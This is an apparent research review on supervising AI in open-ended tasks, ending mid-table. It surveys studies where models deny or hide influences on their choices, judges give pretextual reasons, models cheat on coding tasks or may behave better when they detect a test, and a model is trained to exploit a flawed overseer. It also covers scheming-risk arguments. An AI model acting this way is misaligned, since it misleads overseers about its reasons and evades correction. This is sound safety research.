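*Principled Under Pressure* (2026) gives evidence that written deliberation can affect a moral choice. It tested whether models would act against their own moral judgment under pressure. After reasoning about the moral stakes, OLMo-3 favored the violating choice only 72% as much as it did after working on a non-moral task, and Llama-3.1 only 30% as much. Simply naming the norm at stake accounted for about a third of the effect on OLMo-3. The researchers had to cut off most of OLMo-3's reasoning before it finished. Still,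 written reasoning can influence a model that doesn't need it, so the argument from necessity is no reason to dismiss all moral reasoning as having no effect on the choice.

Other influences can remain hidden. Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, asked models which of two groups to save, such as five young people or six old ones. They added a short cue favoring one group, such as a claim that a helpful and thoughtful assistant would favor it, and then the matching cue for the other group. On average, the cues shifted choices by 15.0 percentage points on this task, 17.7 on questions about stereotypes and 12.3 on everyday dilemmas. Repeating the prompts without a cue changed the results by at most 2.5 points.

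Some cues had the opposite of their intended effect. The researchers later asked the models about a sample of these cases. In 78% of them, the model identified the cue but denied that it had affected the choice. DeepSeek was an exception on the saving task, where it usually admitted that the cue had pushed it the other way.

The 78% figure overstates how often a model was wrong about itself. If a cue raises the rate of a choice from 50% to 65%, it could have changed as few as 15 choices in 100, and a model that always denied being influenced could be right about the other 85. Some of the denials must be false, but the experiment doesn't show which. The models also gave these explanations after choosing, so their denials don't show what their earlier reasoning contained.

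Reasoning didn't remove the influence of the cues, though it changed which ones worked. Emotional appeals and statements of the user's preference became less effective, while examples of earlier choices became much more effective. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) also found that no amount of extra reasoning reduced anchoring, in which estimates shift toward an irrelevant number. Telling the models to restate every number in the prompt seemed to help slightly, but with only five questions, the improvement could be due to chance.

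*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports a different kind of mismatch, between the moral reasons some models give and the actions they choose. The researchers put six classic dilemmas to 13 models and used an LLM to classify the responses by Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment to universal principles. About 86% of responses fell in the top two stages. Across all models, the stage of reasoning was fairly strongly associated with the action chosen, but some models, including gpt-oss-120b and Llama 4 Scout, gave high-stage reasons for actions the researchers considered more typical of lower stages.

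A mismatch between the moral stage of a model's reasoning and that of its action is weaker evidence of unfaithfulness than it sounds. Kohlberg's stages describe how people justify a choice, and two people at the same stage can choose opposite actions. For example, a person could act on principle either by stealing a drug to save a life or by refusing to steal it. Finding a mismatch therefore depends on assigning a stage to the action itself. Adding a hint or changing a detail would give better evidence, because it would show what influenced the choice.

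### Tests on judges and decisions about people

The most direct comparison between factual and open-ended tasks concerns LLM judges. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) had six judges choose between answers to factual questions and between stories from LitBench, using 100 pairs of each. They attached invented labels to the texts, such as a date of 1950 for one and 2025 for the other, then swapped the labels. A judge that based its choice only on the writing would choose the same text both times.

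On factual answers, swapping the dates shifted Gemma-3-27B's choices by 37 percentage points, and its explanations mentioned the dates 46% of the time. On stories, its choices shifted by 31 points, but its explanations never mentioned the dates. Qwen3-235B mentioned the dates 57% of the time on factual answers and 5% on stories, though its choices shifted by nearly the same amount on both. Marioriyad and colleagues conclude that whether a model explicitly recognizes a cue depends on the domain.

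The other four judges never mentioned the dates on factual answers, so their rate of mentioning them could not fall on stories. Judges also have more reason to mention a date when judging a scientific explanation, which can be out of date, than when judging a story. Five of the six judges were influenced less by the dates on stories than by those on factual answers, although the paper describes the effect of such cues as stronger on creative writing. The result suggests that the influence is harder to see in open-ended judging, but not that it is larger.

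An earlier study of the same kind, *The Silent Judge* (2025), found that judges explained such verdicts by citing clarity, fluency or completeness. These explanations are hard to refute, because one of two decent texts can nearly always be described as clearer. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Kumar, 2026) compares two ways of limiting the problem, one of which makes the judge commit to its evidence before it scores and ranks the texts.

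LLM judges can also reason accurately and then give a score that doesn't follow from their reasoning. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) compared LLM judges with experts who graded students' math solutions. In two of its examples, the judge identified the student's main error but still gave too many marks. The written reasoning was more useful for identifying the error, which could be checked, than for setting the score, which required deciding how many marks to deduct.

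Hiring and lending decisions involve the same kind of weighing. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to propose factors that might affect a decision, such as an applicant's religion, and to write two versions of each application that differ in that factor. A factor counts as an unmentioned influence if it has a statistically significant effect on decisions and the model making them cites it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision flipped.

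Tests of seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions found several such factors, mostly with effects of 2 to 6 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans for members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than for otherwise identical applicants, and cited religion in 12.4% of the pairs where its decisions differed. In one pair, it treated the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem for one applicant but said good credit outweighed the same ratio for the other. Decisions can also differ by chance, so religion won't have caused every difference where it went unmentioned, and the consistent gap over 2,500 applications is better evidence than any single pair.

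The study also includes a small test of transfer from checkable problems to loan decisions. QwQ-32B learned to reason through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, while a related model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, did not. The factors under test appeared in the two models' reasoning about loans at almost the same rate, and the researchers found the same number of unmentioned influences in each. Training on checkable problems evidently did not make QwQ-32B's reasoning disclose more of what influenced its lending decisions. One pair of models is too few to show how general this result is.

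All of these decisions have only two possible outcomes, so the researchers could count changes. Direct tests on free-form advice and political questions remain scarce. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues adapted their method to political opinions, but they report how far a model's views moved when it impersonated a Democrat or a Republican, which shows its political leaning more than the faithfulness of its reasons. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) tests open queries by planting a reason in the model's thinking, for example that it should avoid naming Einstein because pseudo-scientists have misused his name. The planted reasons affected the outputs, but models tended not to disclose them.

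### What faithful reasons would look like in a judgment

For a calculation, faithful reasoning contains the steps that led to the result. A judgment can rest on several considerations at once, and an explanation may list the right ones but misreport how much each counted. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) tested this with choices that have no correct answer. A model chose between two drugs, policies or software products, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes, and named the attribute that mattered most.

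To estimate what had really mattered, they fitted a formula to the model's earlier choices:

$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_f \beta_f\, d_f.$$

Here $p$ is the probability of choosing option A, $d_f$ is A's lead on attribute $f$, and $\beta_f$ is the weight of that attribute. Suppose A is one level better on efficacy, which has a weight of 2, and two levels worse on safety, which has a weight of 0.8. Efficacy contributes 2 and safety contributes −1.6. If the options don't differ in any other way, then under the formula A has a 60% chance of being chosen and efficacy is the deciding attribute.

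The formula predicted 80.4% of new choices, but the attribute it identified matched the one the model named only 61.0% of the time. Even 61% may overstate how faithful the models' explanations are, because an option often leads on just one or two of the four attributes, which leaves few plausible reasons to name. If the attribute levels are random and the model prefers whichever option leads on more attributes, a model that named one of its choice's advantages at random would match about 48% of the time, allowing for the choices the formula gets wrong.

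Reasoning improved the match for three of the four model families on all three subjects, by 11 points on average. The match fell for the fourth, Ministral, whose reasoning version was also less predictable. Freedman and Toni caution that their formula is a reconstruction and may be wrong about what drove a choice. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) reduces that uncertainty by training models to use weights chosen in advance, and concludes that models can describe the weights that guide them.

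Another way to assess a reason is to check whether it predicts what the model would do if the facts were different. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to ordinary prompts. In one case, a model turned a lighthearted comedy into a story of psychological decline. An AI investigator traced this to the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted", and the story stayed comic when "I'm hooked on" was changed to "I love". The test doesn't require knowing how the story should have gone, but someone has to define which behavior to count, such as whether the story turns dark. The researchers excluded unstable details like a character's name.

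Karvonen and colleagues also warn against substituting hints for such tests. They cite work by Hase and Potts in which a training method improved results by 35 points when researchers planted a hint, but by only 2 points on benchmark questions more generally. A planted hint is one known influence on one known answer, whereas an ordinary response has varied influences that nobody has listed.

The same test could apply to the care home example. If a model says it based its advice on the mother's falls, a researcher can remove them from the description and ask again. If the advice stays the same, the explanation could still be true, because her failing memory alone might have been enough for the same recommendation. The researcher would need to remove the reasons separately and together, repeat each version many times, and measure how often the advice changes. This would show whether the model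 had reported its reasons accurately, even if the siblings never agreed on whether those reasons were good.

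## Relying on generalisation from checkable tasks

The methods so far try to supervise open-ended work directly. Developers could instead train or test a model on tasks they can check, and trust that the results extend to other tasks. If a model that learned to be careful and honest on checkable tasks stayed that way when advising the siblings about the care home, developers wouldn't need to grade that advice.

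Skill and alignment need separate evidence. A model trained on math might get better at comparing the siblings' options without becoming more willing to admit what it doesn't know. Skill may also carry over more easily than alignment. A model that makes mistakes with logarithms will sooner or later write a program that fails, whatever the program is for, and can then correct itself. A model that has learned to flatter people may never meet a comparable failure, because people often like being flattered.

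### Skills learned from math and code

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 20 open reasoning models. Most of those that did well at math did not carry their gains over to other domains.

The models differed in size, data and training method, so the researchers also ran a controlled comparison. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on the same math problems in different ways. In supervised training, it learned to reproduce correct solutions written by a larger model. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, it generated its own solutions and was rewarded for correct ones. The table gives average accuracy on three groups of four benchmarks each.

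| Version of the model | Math | Other reasoning (science, code, planning, medicine) | Tasks that need little reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.7% | 30.2% | 45.7% |
| Supervised training | 49.8% | 45.3% | 21.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.8% | 51.0% | 53.2% |

The paper gives an average of 60.0% for reinforcement learning on other reasoning tasks, but the four scores it reports average 51.0%. Either way, both methods taught the model math, and supervised training made it much worse at the simplest tasks. For example, its accuracy at following instructions fell from 69.2% to 42.3% after supervised training, while it was 70.0% after reinforcement learning.

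Huan and colleagues summarize such results in a transferability index,

$$\text{TI} = 100 \times \frac{\text{average relative gain on the other benchmarks}}{\text{average relative gain on math}},$$

where a relative gain is the improvement divided by the original score. On the tasks that need little reasoning, the index is +29.3 for reinforcement learning and −41.2 for supervised training. The positive figure depends heavily on one benchmark, which asks questions about a conversation. The model's score there rose from 10.0% to 28.2%, a relative gain of 182%. Without that benchmark, the index would be about 5. Reinforcement learning clearly did much less harm than supervised training, but the evidence that it helped with simple tasks is thin.

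The 2026 conference version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* attributes the difference to whether a model learns from its own attempts. Supervised training also transfers better when the model trains on text it wrote itself. When a model imitates another model's text, it drifts further from its original behavior and loses skills that the math problems don't use. The earlier version measured this drift in the model's internal representations. On tasks that need little reasoning, the average drift was almost the same for reinforcement learning (36.9) as for supervised training (38.2), although the scores were 32 points apart. The drift in the models' outputs differed more clearly between the two methods.

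*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found less transfer from reinforcement learning. It compared 18 open models, before and after this training, on 16 benchmarks. On average, accuracy rose by 2.87 percentage points in the domains a model had trained on and fell by 3.19 points in the others.

Those averages depend heavily on three models, which account for the whole contrast. The other 15 gained an average of 1.2 points in their own domains and 1.3 points elsewhere. Eight of the 18 models became worse even in their own domains. Dropping only the worst cases biases the comparison, but it shows how poorly the averages represent a typical model.

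The researchers' controlled runs are better evidence. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model three times, once on math, once on code, and once on knowledge-based subjects such as law and medicine, using 40,000 problems each time. Training on math raised math accuracy by 3.1 points but lowered accuracy outside math by 1.8 points. Code accuracy improved, so the loss came from the knowledge-based subjects. Training on code also made the model worse at those subjects. When the researchers repeated the math training on a Llama model, accuracy outside math rose by a statistically significant 1.4 points, so the effect also depends on the starting model.

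Training on the knowledge-based subjects improved the model's math. Hu and colleagues suggest that loosely structured reasoning includes the skills that structured reasoning needs. But the same training made the model worse at the knowledge-based subjects, so it's hard to say what the model learned.

The two papers may disagree partly because their models had different starting points. Qwen3-14B-Base had only learned to predict text, and such a model can score badly because it doesn't answer in the expected form. It scored 10.7% on a planning benchmark, while every trained version scored above 65%. That gain looks more like learning to answer in the expected form than learning to plan by doing math. Hu and colleagues avoided starting from such models, partly because they may not follow basic instructions. Their smaller gains may therefore be closer to what reinforcement learning adds to a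 model that already answers questions properly.

Both papers test skill, and their benchmarks have answer keys, including those on law and medicine, so they measure transfer from one kind of checkable task to another. If training on math doesn't help a model answer law exam questions, we have less reason to expect it to help with legal advice, but neither experiment measured advice.

### Whether broader training would change this

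Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects reinforcement learning to generalize more broadly as developers move from math contests to code and then to many other tasks. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), he compares it with the early history of language models. GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of fiction, and getting better at that fiction didn't help much with other text. GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the internet and began to do things it had not been trained to do, such as continuing a list of house sizes and prices in a way that amounted to a rough linear regression. Given this view, Amodei would not be surprised that training on one domain generalizes poorly.

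He also says that "substantial generalization" from verifiable to unverifiable tasks is already happening. He is 90% confident that AI systems will reach the level he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. His one fundamental doubt is about tasks that are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel.

This is a reasonable extrapolation from what happened with text, and the single-domain experiments aren't evidence against it. But the interview contains no measurements of transfer to unverifiable tasks, and broader training makes transfer harder to measure. Once developers train a model on hundreds of kinds of task, it may do well on a new one because it has practiced something very similar, as Bowkis and colleagues argue about writing.

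Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, are more doubtful and see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. Recent tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, offer some support for this view. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR also found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. In its original results, the length of tasks the best models could complete had doubled every four months.

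METR's results show a gap at one point in time, and showing that the gap is growing would take at least two measurements on the same open-ended tasks. Amodei's view and the "growing chasm" can both be right, since performance on open-ended tasks could improve steadily while performance on verifiable tasks improves faster. The two views differ more over whether developers can count on performance on open-ended tasks to catch up. Both views concern skill, and a model that is excellent at designing evaluations could still design one that makes its own developer look better than it should.

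### Beneficial behavior learned in one domain

The most extensive evidence that alignment can transfer comes from OpenAI. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) asked whether good behavior spreads to unrelated settings, as bad behavior is known to do. Models that learn something narrow and harmful, such as writing insecure code, can start to deceive people or give harmful advice in tasks that have nothing to do with code.

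They chose 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness, openness to correction and avoiding unnecessary risk. A language model then wrote conversations that tested each trait in one of 12 domains, with criteria for grading the response. In one conversation, a user wants an engineer's plan for brightening the lights on a fleet of warehouse robots before an important visitor arrives, although most are in the middle of a job. The criteria favor the plan with the least risk and require the response to state what risk remains.

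The researchers replaced 5% of an ordinary reinforcement learning mixture with these conversations. A comparison model received the same amount of training on the ordinary mixture alone. They tested both models on 53 other evaluations of alignment, safety and usefulness in health.

| Training on beneficial traits | Evaluations improved | Average change | Significant improvements | Significant declines |
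|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 domains | 44 of 53 | +9.1 points | 30 | 3 |
| Health only | 17 of 19 | +11.3 points | 14 | 1 |

The second row is more surprising. A model that had practiced good behavior only in conversations about health became less likely to cheat on impossible coding tasks. Its score for avoiding such cheating rose from 13.6% to 40.0%, and its score for avoiding deception in its written reasoning rose from 59.5% to 66.3%. Its score on a test of general misalignment improved by 3.7 points, which could be chance. In the other direction, a model trained without any health or science conversations still improved on health evaluations.

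The reward mattered more than the conversation topics. Seven of ten representative evaluations improved significantly with the original reward, but none did when Jagadeesh and colleagues used the same conversations and rewarded general helpfulness and following instructions instead.

Some of the improvement came with more refusals, which rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment evaluations and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday conversations. Refusals can't account for most of the improvement, because the trait-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations in cases where neither model refused.

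The model might also have learned to recognize tests and behave well in them. To check this, the researchers looked at the 16 evaluations that use data from real users. The trait-trained model did better on 14 of them, with an average gain of 3.6 points across the 16. That implies an average gain of about 11.5 points on the other 37 evaluations, about three times the gain on real user data. We would expect this gap if the model behaved better when it noticed a test, but ordinary conversations may also contain less bad behavior to remove. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't ruled out the first explanation.

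This study tests alignment, and its domains are different enough to make the transfer impressive. But the training used open-ended conversations rather than checkable tasks. The responses were graded against written criteria, so someone had already decided what a good response looked like. The model also improved on checkable tasks, including a gain of 7.1 points on a software engineering benchmark. The transfer therefore ran from open-ended tasks to checkable ones, as in Anthropic's April 2026 study of weak-to-strong training.

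It is also unclear how far the evaluations differ from the training. A test for cheating on code and a conversation about a false medical citation may both depend on a general tendency toward honesty. Jagadeesh and colleagues include this possibility in their hypothesis that a few underlying tendencies drive many kinds of aligned behavior. Their evidence for such tendencies in existing models is modest. Across OpenAI's models from o3 to GPT-5.5, the average rank correlation between one alignment evaluation and another was 0.107, which is more than chance would produce but means that a model's rank on one evaluation is a weak predictor of its rank on another.

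The benefits also lasted to some extent when the researchers tried to make the models behave badly. When a prompt told the models to act as a bad medical adviser, the comparison model's average score on five health evaluations fell by 0.25 and the trait-trained model's by 0.12. When the researchers instead trained models to give bad medical advice, the damage to general alignment was much smaller in a model that had first gone through trait training. However, they compared it with a model that had received no reinforcement learning, so ordinary reinforcement learning may explain some of the difference.

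### From safety benchmarks to open-ended audits

Anthropic's August 2026 study of ten alignment failures comes closer to testing the transfer that matters for the streetlight problem. Chen and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 agents develop training methods to fix one failure at a time in small open models. The agents tried to raise scores on three to five benchmarks per failure, and the researchers then tested the methods in audits with no fixed questions.

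To discourage the agents from exploiting one benchmark, the researchers measured the share of the distance to a perfect score that a method closed on each, and took the geometric mean:

$$\text{score} = (c_1 c_2 \cdots c_n)^{1/n}.$$

A method that closes 40% of the distance on two benchmarks and none on a third has an ordinary average of 27% but a geometric mean of zero. The researchers also kept one benchmark hidden from the agents. For prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions planted in the material it is reading, the hidden benchmark required the model to use software tools, while the visible ones did not.

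For every failure, the highest-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The researchers chose the leading method that did best on this benchmark and tested it in the audits. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran the audits by inventing scenarios, talking to the model for one, three or five turns, and grading its worst behavior. The trained models behaved better than the untrained ones for almost every failure and conversation length. The same held for models up to 4.7 times the size of the originals.

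This is direct evidence that improvements in alignment can extend from benchmarks to open-ended situations. The evidence is stronger because no one used the audit results to choose the methods. Methods that the agents developed against only one benchmark did not generalize, which fits Amodei's point about breadth.

Only the scenario in the audit was open-ended. The researchers told the auditor to look for the same behavior the benchmarks measured and gave it a scoring guide. For sycophancy, that behavior was giving in to a user's stated belief instead of keeping to the truth. A model that held firm on facts but praised the siblings for whatever they had already decided might pass. The audit shows that a fix can survive a change of setting, but defining the failure differently would require a different test.

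A further experiment shows that methods with similar benchmark scores can affect behavior differently. The researchers had agents submit only methods that a language model considered novel. These methods did as well as or better than the ordinary ones on the benchmarks. In the audits, however, the novel method was much better at reducing power seeking and worse at reducing sycophancy.

The fixes also reduced accuracy at following instructions, but the researchers' check on general ability was too weak to detect this. Accuracy fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The check could detect only falls of more than about 11 to 13 points, so each fall was within the margin of error and counted as a pass. But falls in all ten cases are hard to attribute to chance, so the passes are not good evidence that the training left this skill intact.

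In a separate experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which reached an alignment score of 65% in the audits, compared with 72% for the released model. The agent was directly trying to raise the audit score, so the result shows what it could achieve on a measured target but gives no evidence of transfer to an unmeasured one.

### When nobody can score the real task

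Chen and colleagues chose failures with benchmarks partly because Bowkis and colleagues argue that automating alignment research becomes dangerous where human judgment is systematically flawed. Bowkis and colleagues criticise a plan in which AI agents do a growing share of the research on whether their successors are safe. Each generation helps to estimate the probability that the next one is scheming, which means pursuing a hidden goal. If the estimate is low enough, developers deploy the new model and it joins the research on its successor.

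Bowkis and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that the agents are not scheming. The plan could still fail, because some of the agents' work involves judgments that people can't reliably check. For example, an agent might run an honesty test correctly on a small model and then draw the wrong conclusion about a larger one.

To train agents for such work, developers could use an easier task as a proxy. Suppose the task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. Developers can't score that directly, but they can train an agent to predict the results of existing honesty evaluations and check its predictions. An agent that predicts well may have learned a lot about why models behave as they do. But if the existing evaluations miss an important kind of dishonesty, the agent can predict their results perfectly without learning anything about that kind. To find out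 whether the training worked, developers would have to score the experiments the agent designs, which is the problem the proxy was meant to avoid.

Flawed human research has the same problem, but the paper gives several reasons to expect it to be worse with AI agents. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Agents also make mistakes that a person wouldn't think to look for, such as putting a secret test for scheming in a file whose name reveals the test to the model. And agents can produce research faster than people can review it.

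Bowkis and colleagues warn that the first clear sign of an error about alignment might come from a misaligned model already in use, whereas experiments eventually corrected the physicists who believed in the ether. The warning applies most strongly to failures that a model would hide, or that would be disastrous the first time they happened. Sycophancy and false claims show up in ordinary use, so developers can measure and correct them over many versions. The favorable results from OpenAI and Anthropic mostly concern failures that current models already show, so they are good evidence about those failures but weaker evidence about hidden ones.

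The paper describes two ways to validate a proxy. Researchers could get better at scoring the real task, perhaps with debate or another form of scalable oversight. Alternatively, they could understand generalisation well enough to predict it. They could practise either approach on substitute tasks whose answers they already know.

### Predicting transfer from similar cases

In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) had already proposed a way to make such predictions. Developers can't directly observe whether a reward model generalizes to instructions nobody can judge, but they can test other kinds of generalization. If a reward model trained on easy math judges university problems correctly, that is some reason to expect it to judge still harder work correctly. The researchers compare this to testing aircraft parts in a wind tunnel.

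Researchers built 69 pairs of datasets, trained a reward model on one dataset in each pair, and tested it on the other. Many of the results were impressive. For example, a LLaMA model with 30 billion parameters, trained to judge Python programs, chose the better answer to questions about American history 84% of the time. A developer might conclude that the model had learned to judge how well answers follow instructions in general.

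Other pairs showed that the model hadn't learned to judge replies by whether they followed the instruction. In these pairs, the reply that followed the instruction was not the one that sounded more like ordinary text. In one type, the instruction forbade something but mentioned a reward of $100 for doing it. Reward models trained on normal instructions often preferred the disobedient reply. Across all the pairs, the LLaMA model agreed with the correct labels 66% of the time, and with a simple rule that picks whichever reply is more predictable as text 70% of the time.

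The usefulness of an analogy depends on which alternative explanations it can rule out. The history questions were far from Python in subject, but the correct answers probably also read more naturally, so a model could succeed for the wrong reason. The $100 example is closer in form to ordinary instructions and reveals more. For the siblings, a developer should worry less about whether the training data mentioned care homes than about whether it included cases where the honest answer differed from the comforting one.

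Clymer and colleagues collected 15 of the hardest pairs into a benchmark and tested seven ways of training or prompting the model. On six of the pairs, the best method did about as well as guessing, or worse. Larger models generalized better between distant subjects, but on average they did no better on the pairs designed to expose a wrong lesson. Results for smaller models predicted the 30-billion-parameter model's results quite well, with a correlation of 0.74 for a model with 3 billion parameters and 0.95 for one with 13 billion. Researchers could therefore test an analogy on a smaller model first, at least within this tenfold range of sizes.

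One of the 15 pairs goes from a checkable task to an open-ended one. The model trains on math and then has to predict which comment on a persuasion forum got more votes. But a student who reviewed a sample of the forum data agreed with only 61% of the labels, so a low score may be due as much to the votes as to the model. Clymer and colleagues also warn that a model can do well on all their tasks by imitating human judgment, which won't be enough for work that people can't judge. Someone still has to decide whether the test tasks resemble the real ones, and that decision is itself an open-ended task.

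### Ten favorable studies with one shared weakness

Developers could try to make up for uncertain transfer by collecting more evidence. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest a new model isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, they make a strong case together. But they may all assume the same theory of how models behave, for instance that training selects one of many characters the model can play. If that theory is wrong, all ten papers could be misleading, even if every experiment was done correctly.

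A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose each study has a 0.8 probability of a favorable result if the model is safe and 0.4 if it is unsafe. Each favorable result then doubles the odds that the model is safe. Starting from even odds, ten favorable results give

$$\left(\frac{0.8}{0.4}\right)^{10} = 1{,}024 \text{ to } 1.$$

Now suppose there is a 20% chance that none of the studies carries over to the real situation. In that case, they come out favorable with probability 0.8 even if the model is unsafe. The odds become

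$$\frac{0.8^{10}}{0.2 \times 0.8^{10} + 0.8 \times 0.4^{10}} \approx 5 \text{ to } 1.$$

The chance that the model is unsafe has risen from about one in a thousand to about one in six, even though every study was still favorable. More studies of the same kind would barely help. Three studies alone would give odds of 3.3 to 1 that the model is safe, and no number of them could raise the odds above 5 to 1.

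The damage comes mainly from the studies failing together. The next table holds each study's chance of failure at 20% and changes only how the failures are connected.

| How the studies could fail to carry over | Odds after ten favorable results |
|---|---|
| They can't fail | 1,024 to 1 |
| Each has its own 20% chance | 165 to 1 |
| Two groups of five, each with its own 20% chance | 20 to 1 |
| All ten share one 20% chance | 5 to 1 |

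Dividing the same ten studies between two approaches with unrelated weaknesses makes the odds four times as good. In practice, it's hard to know whether weaknesses are unrelated. Bowkis and colleagues point out that studies can share methods, AI agents can share training data, and human reviewers can share biases. A group of papers can even depend on one another when no two of them appear connected. Relying on a few important papers would keep the connections simple, but if an AI agent chooses the papers, everything depends on its choice.

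Multiple results from one study can also be weaker evidence than the same number of independent experiments. This is true of the 44 improved evaluations in OpenAI's main experiment, which all tested the same trained model, and of Anthropic's audits of ten failures, which all used the same model as auditor and judge.

Good results also can't show that the studies carry over to open-ended tasks. If safe and unsafe models were equally likely at the start, ten favorable results out of ten should raise the estimated chance that the studies don't carry over from 20% to 33%. This is because studies that would look favorable for any model are more likely to produce a perfect record. To lower that chance, researchers need a model that they independently know has something wrong with it, so they can check whether the studies would have detected the problem.

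## Studying open-ended tasks by building in a known answer

Researchers can test a method for supervising AI systems on an open-ended task if they know an answer that the supervisor doesn't. They can get the answer from experts, give the supervisor a known weakness, plant a bias in a judge, or wait for later events to settle the question.

### Sandwiching

*The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021) proposed studying tasks at which a model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another. In its main example, people without medical training would try to get good medical advice from a model trained on far more medical text than they had read. Doctors would take part only at the end, to score the result.

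Bowman and colleagues describe the full procedure as two loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts work with the model until they believe it does the task reliably, and the experts then check whether the non-experts are right. In the outer loop, researchers revise the method and repeat the test. They aim for a method that non-experts can apply correctly on the first attempt.

Their 2022 experiment was simpler. Participants could chat with the model but not retrain it, and answer keys took the place of experts.

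| Who answered | Exam questions (MMLU) | Questions about a story, with five minutes to answer (QuALITY) |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, simple prompt | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

These figures come from four people per task. Bowman and colleagues excluded a fifth person from each task who beat the model without help, because sandwiching requires a model that outperforms the unaided participant. They also revealed the right answer after every question, which nobody could do for a real supervisor. On the stories, participants found the model more helpful with facts than with interpretation, where it was more likely to make things up.

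In *Confirmation bias*, Gabriel Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the conversations and proposed a simple explanation for the gain on exam questions. People may have answered when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's. A rough calculation supports this. Suppose people know a share $k$ of the answers and guess among four options on the rest. Their unaided score of 57.2% then implies that

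$$k + \tfrac{1}{4}(1 - k) = 0.572, \quad \text{so } k \approx 0.43.$$

If they accept the model's answer instead of guessing, and the model is right on 57.2% of those questions, they score

$$0.43 + 0.57 \times 0.572 \approx 0.76.$$

That is almost exactly what they scored with the model's help. The close match is partly luck, since questions that people can't answer are probably harder for the model too. But participants could have achieved most of the gain without questioning the model's answers. They also did best when they didn't consult the model, and their conversations were longer when they ended up wrong. The explanation doesn't fit the story questions, because nobody had time to read the whole story, but the model could find a passage for the participant to check.

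Cotra expected that methods that worked in sandwiching experiments would have a good chance of still working once models overtook the experts. Deferring to the model is a counterexample, because it helps only while people know some answers that the model gets wrong, and there are fewer of those as the model improves.

In the first of two experiments by Recchia and colleagues, GPT-3.5 scored 75% alone, while people who could chat with it scored 69%. People who also read one argument for each answer scored 73%, which was not significantly different from the model's 75%.

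In the main experiment, 106 freelancers answered 48 two-option questions on law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. They read GPT-4's answer to each question and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half of them also received GPT-4's suggestions about what to check. The freelancers averaged 73% with the suggestions and 74% without, and accepting all of GPT-4's answers would have scored 75%.

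The research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answers even when those answers were wrong. Some took a failure to find contrary evidence as confirmation. The suggestions were also poor, and experts thought that only 39% of those given for GPT-4's wrong answers would have led a non-expert toward the right one. The research still had some use, because participants moved less toward wrong answers than toward right ones. Recchia and colleagues caution that their results tell us little about stronger methods such as debate over several rounds. They recommend comparing any method with open consultancy, and they knew of no published method that had beaten it with human judges and a frontier model as the consultant.

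Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, tried sandwiching on a more open-ended task, writing the requirements for a website. They mostly used a language model as the client. It had a detailed description of the site but opened with a vague request, such as one for a recipe-sharing platform. Under their method, the client answered multiple-choice questions about one feature at a time, and an LLM judge then counted how many of the hidden requirements appeared in the finished document.

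With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the method met 55.4% of the requirements, compared with 35.9% for ordinary conversation. This is the paper's headline improvement of 54%, but it falls to 31% when the document's five parts are weighted equally. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the method beat Anthropic's standard coding tool by only two percentage points. The simulated client also knew exactly what it wanted, whereas many real clients find out only when they see a draft. The experiment therefore tests how well the questions draw out wishes the client already has.

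### Overseers with known flaws

A sandwiching experiment relies on the weaknesses its supervisors already have, but a researcher can also choose a weakness and train a model to exploit it. *Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* does this in the word game described earlier, where a model gives a clue and a fixed program guesses words similar to it. The true score is the number of good words the program guesses before it reaches a bad one. One simulated overseer ignores two of the four bad words, and another underweights those two.

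Ordinary training might fail to find such a flaw, so a good result could be luck. To address this, the researchers rewarded the model for scoring well with the flawed overseer and badly with a flawless one. The table shows true scores with and without this extra reward.

| Overseer's flaw | Critic? | Ordinary training | Rewarded for exploiting the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores bad words | No | 2.78 | 1.73 |
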